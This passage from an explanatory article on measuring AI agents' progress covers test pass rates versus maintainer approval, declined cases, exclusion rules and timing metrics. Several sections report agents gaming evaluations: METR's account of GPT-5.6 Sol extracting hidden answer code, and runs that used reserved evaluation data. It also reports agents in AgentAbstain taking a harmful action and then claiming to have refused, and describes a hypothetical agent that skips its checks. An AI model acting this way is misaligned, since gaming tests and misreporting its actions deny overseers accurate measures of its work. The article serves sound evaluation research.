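| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The automatic tests separated working code from broken code fairly well. They gave almost no information about the other four problems, which were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing submission, while the original tasks had taken their developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent had therefore done useful work, but less than passing the tests would suggest.

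Four passing submissions is a very small sample, the projects had unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also approved only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which the projects had accepted. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers' approval rate for AI changes was about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate.

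For a claim of improvement, the comparison between successive models matters more than the gap between test scores and maintainer approval. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of tasks with changes that passed the automatic tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely moved. Many of the newly passing changes had poor code quality. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the two measures differed entirely because of how the changes were scored. Across all five models, maintainer approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because it depends on which models are included.

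A high score can also come from breaking the rules. In the flight-delay study, ten of the 312 runs had trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch they were predicting, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs.

An agent that skips its checks is harder to notice. Suppose the old version runs a project's full test suite before submitting its work, and the new version stops once the bug seems to be fixed. If the evaluator's tests cover only that bug, both versions pass, and any damage elsewhere appears only after release. The evaluator should log which checks each version ran and have reviewers grade a sample of the work without knowing which version did it. The sample has to include cases that both versions passed, because skipped checks may not show up in the discordant pairs.

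## Refused, escalated and excluded cases

An agent that can decline cases determines part of its own case mix. Two versions given the same cases can therefore be scored on different ones, and the published success rate depends on which cases the evaluator includes in the denominator.

Suppose the agent from month 1 receives the same 1,000 cases but declines 80 medium and 120 hard ones, and performs exactly as well as before on the rest.

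| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Attempted | 500 | 220 | 80 | 800 |
| Coverage | 100% | 73% | 40% | 80% |
| Solved | 450 | 132 | 16 | 598 |
| Success per attempt | 90% | 60% | 20% | 74.8% |
| Success per arriving case | 90% | 44% | 8% | 59.8% |

When the agent attempted every case, its overall success rate was 67.0% both per attempt and per arriving case. Now the rate per attempt is almost eight points higher, but the rate per arriving case is seven points lower. A vendor could truthfully advertise the increase even though the customer has 72 fewer solved cases.

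The success rate per attempt would be unchanged within each stratum. This describes the agent's ability fairly but doesn't show that the agent now turns away most hard cases. An evaluator therefore also needs the coverage of each stratum, since coverage is 80% overall but only 40% for hard cases.

The example also assumes that the agent declines cases at random within each stratum. If it first declined the cases it was most likely to fail, its success rate per attempt would rise within each stratum as well, as in the item response example.

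### Risk and coverage

Risk is the share of attempted cases that fail. The study of when a system should decline a case dates to Chow's work in 1970, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), and El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised the trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010.

To draw a risk-coverage curve, an evaluator needs a confidence score for every case. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to raise a threshold step by step, drop the cases that score below it, and plot the error rate among the remaining cases against their share of the total. A smaller area under the curve means lower risk on average. But two curves can cross, so the version with the smaller area may be worse at the coverage a company wants.

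If the month-1 agent always declined its hardest cases first, its risk would be 10% at 50% coverage, 21% at 80% and 33% at full coverage. For a given coverage, its risk depends on which cases it declines.

| Cases declined | Solved | Success per attempt | Success per arriving case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 200 at random | 536 | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| 80 medium and 120 hard | 598 | 74.8% | 59.8% |
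| 200 hard | 630 | 78.8% | 63.0% |

If an old version attempts every case and a new one declines a fifth, the evaluator can match their coverage by dropping from the old version's results the fifth of cases in which it has least confidence. Suppose those are 40 medium and 160 hard cases. The old version then solves 614 of the remaining 800, or 76.8%, two points better than the new version's 74.8%. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) calls matched coverage the only fair way to compare a rule that sets its own coverage with methods that need a threshold.

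Both versions must also receive the same workload. An unchanged agent that declined its 200 hardest cases would solve 78.8% of the rest in month 1 and 86.3% in month 2, because month 2 had more easy cases.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, split the risk at a given coverage into two sources, better answers and better choices about what to decline:

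Risk = r₀ ÷ c − A − D × (1 − c) ÷ c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it attempts every case, and c is the coverage. A is the net number of wrong answers that became right, divided by the number of attempts. D is the share of declined cases that the original model would have got wrong. In the example, D is 128 ÷ 200 = 0.64 and A is zero, so the risk is 0.33 ÷ 0.8 − 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2525.

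They used this formula to examine TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain, on factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. If the original models had instead withheld their least confident answers, 84.6% of those answers would have been wrong, using the best of three confidence measures. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better, with an average A of about 5 percentage points. A lower error rate in a model trained to abstain may therefore have little to do with the model knowing when to abstain.

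To calculate D, an evaluator has to find out what would have happened on the declined cases. On a fixed set of cases, this requires rerunning the agent with an instruction to attempt every one. In live work, there is usually no way to find out.

### When declining is right

Declining a hard case can be the right decision if a wrong answer costs more than passing the case to a person. Let h be the cost of a handover and w the cost of a wrong answer, including any work to repair the damage, and let a correct answer cost nothing. An attempt with success probability p then costs (1 − p) × w on average, so declining is cheaper when

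w ÷ h > 1 ÷ (1 − p)

For the month-1 agent, handing over is better than trying only if a wrong answer is more than 1.25 times as bad as a handover on a hard case, 2.5 times on a medium case and 10 times on an easy case. If a person notices every failure at once and takes over, a wrong answer is only slightly worse than a handover, and the agent may as well try. A wrong refund that nobody notices for a month can be much worse than a handover, which strengthens the case for handing over.

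*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule:

Score = [(1 − τ) × solved − τ × failed] ÷ arriving cases

A declined case scores zero, and an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds τ, which is 1 − h ÷ w, where h is the cost of a handover and w is the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs as much as two handovers, τ is 0.5. The agent that attempts everything then scores 0.170, the one that declines 80 medium and 120 hard cases scores 0.198, and the one that declines all 200 hard cases scores 0.230. The first two agents score the same at τ = 0.36, when a wrong answer costs about as much as 1.56 handovers. Below that, the agent that declines medium and hard cases scores lower than the one that attempts everything, even though it succeeds on a larger share of its attempts.

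OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

The older model, o4-mini, answers a slightly larger share of all questions correctly, but gpt-5-thinking-mini is right far more often when it attempts an answer. Under the scoring rule, the newer model does better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.04 times the penalty for handing a question to a person. Above about 1.85 times, sending every question to a person does better than using either model.

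These figures don't show that the newer model is better at equal coverage. If o4-mini answered only 48% of the questions, it would be right on 50% of them if it kept all its right answers, and on 24% if the questions were chosen at random. Its actual accuracy must lie between the two, and only its confidence scores could show where.

### A repair agent that declines bugs

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano et al., 2025) tested a system at Google that declines software bugs its repair agent is unlikely to fix. Before the agent starts, a language model estimates the chance of success from the bug report, and the system declines the bug if the estimate is below 50%. The system can also check finished patches and withhold doubtful ones. The last column below shows the published success rates multiplied by the number of bugs.

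| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate on those bugs | Approximate fixes, out of 174 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11.3% | 20 (11%) |
| Decline unlikely bugs | 39 | 21.5% | 8 (5%) |
| Also withhold all but the highest-rated patches | 12 | 53% | 6 (4%) |

The success rate rises almost fivefold from the first row to the last, while the number of fixes falls by more than two thirds. The last row slightly overstates how well the strict filter performs, because the system could choose among patches from 20 attempts at each bug.

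The filter was better than chance but discarded most of the bugs the agent could fix. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts. The published rates imply that the filter kept only about 17 of those, along with about 21 of the 127 bugs the agent never fixed. The bugs it kept also had longer descriptions that named more pieces of code, so it was partly selecting for well-written reports.

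Cambronero and colleagues designed the filters to save developers' time, and declining these bugs may well have done so. The success rate on the declined bugs was about 8.5%, so declining them saves time if reviewing a patch takes more than about 8.5% of the time a developer would need to fix the bug by hand. The researchers also report that, with patch checks alone, increasingly strict settings raised the success rate on the remaining patches from 14% to 16%, 21% and 29%, but lowered the overall rate of fixes by 2, 4 and 7 percentage points.

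An agent can decline more questions and still answer more of them correctly. *MuninAI* (2026) compares a bare language model with the same model inside an agent scaffold built for research groups. With the scaffold, coverage (the share of questions attempted) fell from 84.4% to 62.8%, but the error rate on attempted questions fell from 51.8% to 10.4%. Multiplying coverage by accuracy gives correct answers to 41% of all questions without the scaffold and 56% with it. Declining alone could not have produced that rise, because declining a question cannot add a correct answer.

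### What counts as declining

Agents' own statements don't reliably show whether they declined. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other, which differs by a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflict between two records. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and correctly declined 59.1% of those they should have declined. Models that carried out a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to decline its counterpart, so a rising success rate is not evidence that an agent has become better at recognising when to decline.

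On the tasks that agents should have declined, 59.9% of runs ended in a proper refusal or a request for clarification. In 19.7%, the agent went ahead with the task. In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but did not explain that it was declining, and in the remaining 2.6% it took the harmful action and then claimed to have refused. For example, several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Evaluators need to classify runs using the log of the agent's actions, because searching the final messages for refusals would count that 2.6% as declined.

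The value of an agent's caution also depends on the workload. In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each handled both tasks correctly in about 59.5% of pairs. But Gemini acted correctly on more of the tasks it should have done (90.5% against 76.5%), while Claude correctly declined more of the tasks it should have declined (79.0% against 65.4%). At these rates, if only one case in ten should be declined, Gemini would handle about 88% of cases correctly and Claude about 77%. Claude could still be the better choice if wrong actions are harmful enough.

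The evaluator should fix rules for the other endings before looking at the results. These would be reasonable:

| Ending | Attempted? | Solved by the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Declined or sent to a person before any work | No | No |
| Sent to a person after work began | Yes | No |
| Timeout or crash | Yes | No |
| User abandoned the session | Yes | Unknown |
| Still open | Yes | Unknown until a fixed deadline |

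Late escalations should count as attempts, because otherwise an agent could keep any failure out of its results by escalating at the last moment. If a person then solves the case, that matters to the customer but should be recorded separately. The evaluator should check the status of every case the same number of days after it arrived. Otherwise the latest month will have the most unfinished cases, which are likely to be its harder ones.

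### Bounds for unknown outcomes

In month 2 of the original example, the agent solved 12 of 80 hard cases, or 15%. Suppose 20 of the 68 recorded failures were sessions that users abandoned, and nobody knows whether those users got what they needed. If the evaluator excludes those sessions, the success rate becomes 12 of 60, or 20%, and the five-point fall from month 1 disappears.

Dropping the 20 cases assumes that the agent solved them as often as the other 60. That may be wrong in either direction, because some users leave when they have their answer and others leave in frustration. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside a randomised experiment with complete follow-up. He recommends starting with the range that requires no assumption about the missing cases:

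Worst case = solved ÷ all cases = 12 ÷ 80 = 15%

Best case = (solved + unknown) ÷ all cases = 32 ÷ 80 = 40%

The width of the range always equals the share of unknown outcomes, which is 25% here. Even with 8,000 hard cases, the range would still be 25 points wide if a quarter of the outcomes were unknown, and the margin of error from chance would add to it. The agent's success rate on hard cases was 20% in month 1, so it could have fallen by as much as five points or risen by as much as 20.

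Such ranges accurately describe what the data can show, though statisticians have long complained that they are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that William Cochran helped propose a similar approach to missing survey answers in 1954 and later played it down for this reason. Assumptions weaker than the usual one can narrow the range. If the evaluator can defend the claim that abandoned cases succeed no more often than finished ones, the best case falls to 20%. Contacting a random sample of the users who left would be better still.

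The bounds can matter even when few cases are missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified after leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks, which could not run on the company's systems, and said the score would be 52.1% if those 23 counted as failures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* also reported its score, 74.9%, on a 477-task subset, which means 71.5% to 76.1% on the full set. Claude Opus 4.1 had just scored 74.5%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.1 Improves Refactoring and Safety, Scores 74.5% SWE-bench Verified* (2025), and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* says its scores cover all 500 tasks. GPT-5 would have needed to solve 16 of the missing 23 to finish ahead on the full set, so the published totals do not show which model led.

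Excluding tasks that fail to run for technical reasons is fairly harmless, since the choice doesn't depend on how the model performed. But companies exclude different tasks, which makes their scores harder to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such exclusions as fairly common and lists test sets of 477, 484 and 489 tasks. If companies published results for each task, anyone could compare two models on the tasks that both were tested on.

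### One exclusion rule and GPT-5.6 Sol

Excluding runs is much more likely to bias a result when the exclusion depends on the agent's behaviour. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR treats the runs with cheating.

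| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only the uncertainty under the standard rule, so it doesn't include the estimate from discarding some runs.

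Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The time horizon comes from a curve fitted to success rates at different task lengths, so losing those tasks leaves the upper end of the curve almost unconstrained. Discarding also treats the model as if it would have done as well on those runs as on similar honest ones, which is too favourable if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting the runs as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed.

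METR used other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That makes the highest estimate hard to believe, but it does not show that the lowest is correct.

The choice of rule can also distort a comparison between versions. If a new version is equally able but cheats more often, its horizon will shrink under the standard rule and grow if cheating counts as success. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the wording could also change the estimate. Rerunning both versions on the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would show how often each succeeds without cheating.

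## Checking claims that an agent is faster

The evidence that an agent has become faster is often its average time on the tasks it solved. This average excludes failed tasks, so it can drop because the agent now fails the slow, hard ones.

Suppose two versions attempt the 1,000 cases of month 1, and both take 5 minutes on an easy case, 20 on a medium one and 60 on a hard one. The old version solves 450 easy, 180 medium and 40 hard cases, as before. The new one solves the same number of easy and medium cases but only 10 hard ones. Its mean time on solved cases is 10.1 minutes, compared with 12.3 for the old version, so it looks 18% faster although it is no faster on cases of any difficulty. Conversely, a version that begins to solve 60-minute cases it used to fail will look slower.

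Dividing the time spent on all attempts by the number of solved cases corrects this. The old version then takes 30.6 minutes per solved case and the new one 32.0. But if the new version gave up after 10 minutes on every hard case it couldn't solve, its time per solved case would fall to 17.2 minutes. Giving up early may be useful, since a person can take over the case 50 minutes sooner, but the customer still has 30 fewer hard cases solved. The evaluator should publish the time per solved case beside the success rate in each stratum.

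*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of calculation with output tokens instead of minutes. On a set of difficult exam questions, the model Gemma produced 0.6% fewer tokens inside a scaffold called OpenCode than it did alone. But it gave 140 correct answers instead of 164, so it used 16.5% more tokens per correct answer.

### Total time and typical time

Task durations are usually skewed, with many short runs and a few very long ones that dominate the total. Zhou and colleagues found that when Gemma used another scaffold, OpenClaw, the longest tenth of its attempts on those questions used 62.2% of the output tokens and produced no correct answers.

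When durations are skewed, two reasonable summaries of the same runs can lead to different conclusions about which version is faster. Suppose both versions solve the same three tasks.

| | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Medium task | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Long task | 90 | 100 | 1.11 |
| Total | 114 | 121 | 1.06 |

The total rises by 6%, because the ten minutes lost on the long task outweigh the three saved on the others. The geometric mean of the three ratios (the cube root of their product) is 0.91, a fall of 9%. It gives every task equal weight, however long the task takes.

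A manager should use the total to estimate how much machine time this workload will need, and the geometric mean to find the factor by which the time for a typical task has changed. *War of the Benchmark Means* (Mashey, 2014) draws a similar distinction for computers, between analysing a known workload and estimating relative performance from a sample of programs.

The ordinary average of the ratios is a poor choice for either purpose because the result depends on which version is the baseline. In an example from *Choosing the Right Mean*, each of two computers appears 5.05 times as fast as the other when it is the baseline. The geometric mean is consistent whichever version is the baseline, and *How not to lie with statistics* recommends it for averaging ratios like these. But it can't be used to predict a bill for machine time. In the three-task example, a company that relied on it to budget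 for a 9% saving would overspend.

### Ratios within difficulty groups

To compare typical speed, the evaluator calculates the logarithm of the ratio of new time to old time for each case that both versions solved. Averaging these logs within each stratum and converting the result back from logarithms gives the geometric mean ratio. On a log scale, a halving and a doubling are equally large changes, and the data are usually less skewed. Mashey's *Summarizing Benchmarks Is No Mean Feat* notes growing evidence that the ratios of processor performance follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logs follow a bell curve.

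The logs also give a margin of error. For the three tasks above, the 95% interval for the typical change runs from −44% to +48%, so three tasks are too few to show whether the agent is faster or slower.

Hard cases again provide little evidence, because both versions solved only 30 of the 200 they attempted in the earlier example. If the log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, a measured saving of 10% on those 30 would have an interval from a 25% saving to an 8% increase. Detecting a true saving of 10% with 80% probability would take about 180 cases that both versions solve, or roughly 1,200 hard cases in all. The 30 are also probably among the easier of the hard cases, so the result may not apply to the rest.

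Separate ratios for each stratum let readers work out the effect on their own workload. If a new version took 10% less time on easy and medium cases and 10% more on hard ones, the typical case in month 1 would take about 6% less time, but total time would rise by 1.7% because hard cases account for most of the minutes.

### Runs that reach the time limit

If an evaluator stops a run after 60 minutes, we know only that the agent needed more than 60 minutes. Statisticians call such a run right-censored. According to *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), most earlier work in its field treated stopped runs as if they had finished at the limit. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) points out that both this and leaving out the stopped runs underestimate the true time.

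Software researchers often use the penalised average runtime, or PAR-k, which counts each timeout as k times the limit:

PAR-k = (total time on solved tasks + k × limit × number of timeouts) ÷ number of tasks

*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) reports these scores for three methods on 240 problems with a 300-second limit. The mean time on solved problems in the table below is calculated from the published figures.

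| Method | Solved | Mean time on solved problems | PAR-1 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 19.6 s | 196 s | 1,895 s |
| TCT | 175 | 20.8 s | 96 s | 828 s |
| CL | 213 | 23.3 s | 54 s | 358 s |

Mean time on solved problems makes the method that solves the fewest problems look the fastest and the one that solves the most look the slowest. Every penalized average runtime (PAR) score reverses that order.

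The choice of penalty is a value judgement about how bad a timeout is, and it can change which agent scores better. With the same 300-second limit, an agent that solves 90 of 100 tasks in 100 seconds each has a PAR-1 of 120 seconds, while one that solves 80 in 10 seconds each has a PAR-1 of 68 seconds. At PAR-10, which *Run2Survive* (2020) uses, the first agent scores better, with 390 seconds against 608. The evaluator should choose the penalty before seeing the results.

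Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study early, can account for unfinished runs without a penalty. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks and solves three of them, after 10, 20 and 40 minutes. A server failure ends the fourth run after 30 minutes, and the fifth is still going at the 60-minute limit. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of tasks still unsolved at each moment. The share falls to 80% at 10 minutes and 60% at 20. At 40 minutes only two runs are still under observation, and one of them succeeds, so the share halves to 30%.

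The area under this curve up to the limit is the restricted mean time, here 36 minutes. The three solved tasks alone average 23 minutes, and counting both stopped runs as finished gives an average of 32. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same method to measure how many steps agents take before they end an episode, up to a limit of 20. If every unsolved run continues to the same limit, the restricted mean equals PAR-1, so the method is mainly useful when unsolved runs stop at different times.

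The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how the run was going. This is usually true when a server fails, but not when a user gives up on a struggling agent. A run that ends with a wrong answer after ten minutes isn't censored, because the agent has finished and failed. When estimating the time to a correct answer, evaluators should count that task as unsolved up to the time limit.

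### Speed at equal quality

The version in an earlier example that skipped the full test suite would also save time. Suppose the old version, which runs the suite, takes 20 minutes per task, and 5% of its results later need an hour of repair by a person. The new version takes 14 minutes, but 20% of its results need that repair. The agent's time falls by 30%, but the average repair time per task rises from 3 minutes to 12, so the total rises from 23 minutes to 26.

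The evaluator should time both versions of the agent until their work passes the same check, including the time spent on any corrections a reviewer asks for.

The agent's running time, the time people spend waiting for it, and the time they spend checking and repairing its work are also worth recording separately. A single total can hide which of them changed, and a minute of a developer's time usually costs far more than a minute of an agent's. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), three AI judges took 77% to 86% of the total time on a trivial coding task. One configuration's agent took 41% longer than another's (41.2 seconds against 29.3), but its total time was lower because the judges happened to finish sooner.

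Token counts can't replace measured time when checking whether an agent is faster. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, an agent produced 24.6% fewer output tokens than the bare model but took 49.6% longer. The measured times depended on tool use, scheduling and the servers that ran the model, any of which could slow an agent even if the agent itself hadn't changed.

Faster code-writing can move the delay to review. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study of more than 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After the companies introduced coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but the average time from proposing a change to merging it rose by 49%. That time includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how much work reviewers did. The share of proposals for which reviewers required changes nearly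 doubled. The companies did not close significantly more of the tasks in their tracking systems.

Human time is harder to measure when one person runs several agents at once. METR (2026) tried to measure it using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. It counted each ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, and only once even if several agents were running. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Failed tasks earned no credit, but the time people spent on them still counted. By this measure, staff completed the tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI.

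METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. The model usually gave longer estimates than people did, and staff used the agent for some low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. The windows also miss time when someone waits or reads for more than ten minutes without typing. A person who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

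### METR's trial with experienced developers

The best-known experiment on whether AI saves time applied several of these safeguards. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI on that task. (The researchers assigned 25 early tasks by a different random scheme, and leaving those out barely changes the result.)

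The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on corrections after another developer's review. The work therefore had to meet roughly the same standard in the projects' usual review whether or not AI was allowed.

Tasks took 34% longer on average when the developers could use AI. But chance had put slightly harder tasks in that group. Before the coin flip, the developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

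log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The forecast measures difficulty, and the assignment can't have influenced it because the forecast was made first. The percentage effect of AI is e^β − 1, which came to +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. As a rough check, dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the forecast ratio of 1.09 gives a similar result, about 1.22.

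The forecasts were good enough for this purpose, since they correlated at 0.59 with actual time on the tasks done without AI. But the developers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. They expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues tested many other explanations for the slowdown. Screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the reported times. About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, but the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even under extreme assumptions about their missing correction time. Developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. Corrections after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

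The result is still fairly fragile. Its lower limit is only +2%, and resampling developers as well as tasks widens the interval somewhat. Developers may also have done more on each task with AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, though this too could be chance, and more code isn't necessarily more useful work. The researchers warn against applying the finding to newer tools or to people who are less familiar with their code.

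The gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust staff surveys about speed. In November 2026, METR reported on Anthropic's internal research after reviewing the company's data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals need not make a whole company faster. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had made them three times as fast (the median answer) but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

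### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors on the log scale if the two estimates are independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the tasks and the people changed as well as the tools. METR calls the new data only very weak evidence for how much the speedup has grown.

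The follow-up probably understates how much AI helps, because developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, as the first section described. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit, but they withhold one task in five, and AI would have halved the time for those. The typical saving across all their tasks would then be about 16%. Some of the keenest users of AI also declined to take part, which biases the estimate in the same direction.

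The 2025 trial already had some of this bias. A participant recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also be too pessimistic for the developers' work as a whole.

Some developers in the follow-up were less likely to finish a task once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. The direction of bias from other problems is less clear. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task took, and some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

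METR still believes that developers probably gain more from AI in early 2026 than its 2025 estimate implies. It is considering designs other than the fixed tasks mentioned in the first section. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none would make developers withhold fewer tasks, but it might drive away even more of the people who rely on AI, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more developers to work without AI.

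## When difficulty is mismeasured or manipulated

METR could correct for harder tasks in its trial because it had the developers' forecasts. Adjusting with a worse record of difficulty can leave a false improvement in place or create one. The record may omit something that makes cases hard, a label may mean different things in different places or months, or someone may change the labels to improve the score. Researchers have studied these problems most closely in hospitals, where the staff who treat patients also record how ill they are.

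### Difficulty that nobody recorded

Suppose an agent solves half of the hard cases in which the user names the faulty file but only a tenth of the other hard cases, and nobody records which users name the file. If the share of hard cases in which users name it rises from 25% in the first month to 45% in a later month, the agent's success rate on hard cases rises from 20% to 28%. The rate rises without any change in the agent because the unrecorded mix of cases within the hard stratum has shifted.

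*Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four ways of adjusting for case mix when treatments were not randomly assigned, and none adequately removed the bias.

Adding variables helps only if they describe the case before the outcome. Van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner (2011), in *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients*, studied 418,566 admissions to six Dutch hospitals over five years. The mortality ratio (an O/E ratio times 100) was 127 for patients admitted once and 35 for those admitted more than 20 times. They suggest adding admission frequency to the model. But a patient who dies during a first admission can't have a second, and this alone produces part of the pattern. When they grouped admissions by the patient's number of previous admissions, the ratios ranged only from 90 to 99. For agents, the number of times a user retries a case would be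 a similarly poor measure of difficulty, because users stop once the agent succeeds.

### The constant risk fallacy

Adjustment can also make a fair comparison unfair when cases are mislabeled. Suppose two teams give identical agents the same 1,000 cases, with the same mix as month 1, and both agents fail 330. The first team labels every case correctly. At the month-1 failure rates, its expected number of failures is also 330, so its O/E ratio is 1.00. The second team's form has "easy" as the default, and staff forget to change it for half of the 200 hard cases. Its records therefore show 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard cases, which gives 260 expected failures and a ratio of 1.27. Adjustment makes the second agent look 27% worse than the first, even though they performed equally well.

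The constant risk fallacy is the assumption that a recorded risk factor carries the same risk everywhere and at all times. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates it with two invented hospitals that have identical patients and 1,500 deaths each. One hospital under-records its patients' other illnesses, so its expected deaths fall to 743 and its mortality ratio rises from 100 to 202.

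A label can mislead even when everyone records it correctly. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals admit people with minor problems as emergencies. The model then predicts too many deaths at those hospitals, which makes them look better than they are. To identify vulnerable labels, Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether the same patient would get a different label at another hospital. The patient's age and sex would stay the same, but a count of their other illnesses might change.

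They also tested whether each risk factor was related to death in the same way at four English hospitals, whose mortality ratios ranged from 88 to 143. The relationship varied for several factors, including emergency admission and the Charlson index, a score for a patient's other illnesses. The differences for the Charlson index shrank as the hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, which supports the view that incomplete records had caused them.

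The evidence on emergency admissions is weaker. Between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergency patients stayed less than a day, depending on the hospital and year. The death rate was 4.6% among these patients and 10.7% among those who stayed longer. At those rates, moving from the lowest to the highest share of short stays would change a hospital's emergency death rate by only about 6% in relative terms, far too little to explain ratios of 88 and 143.

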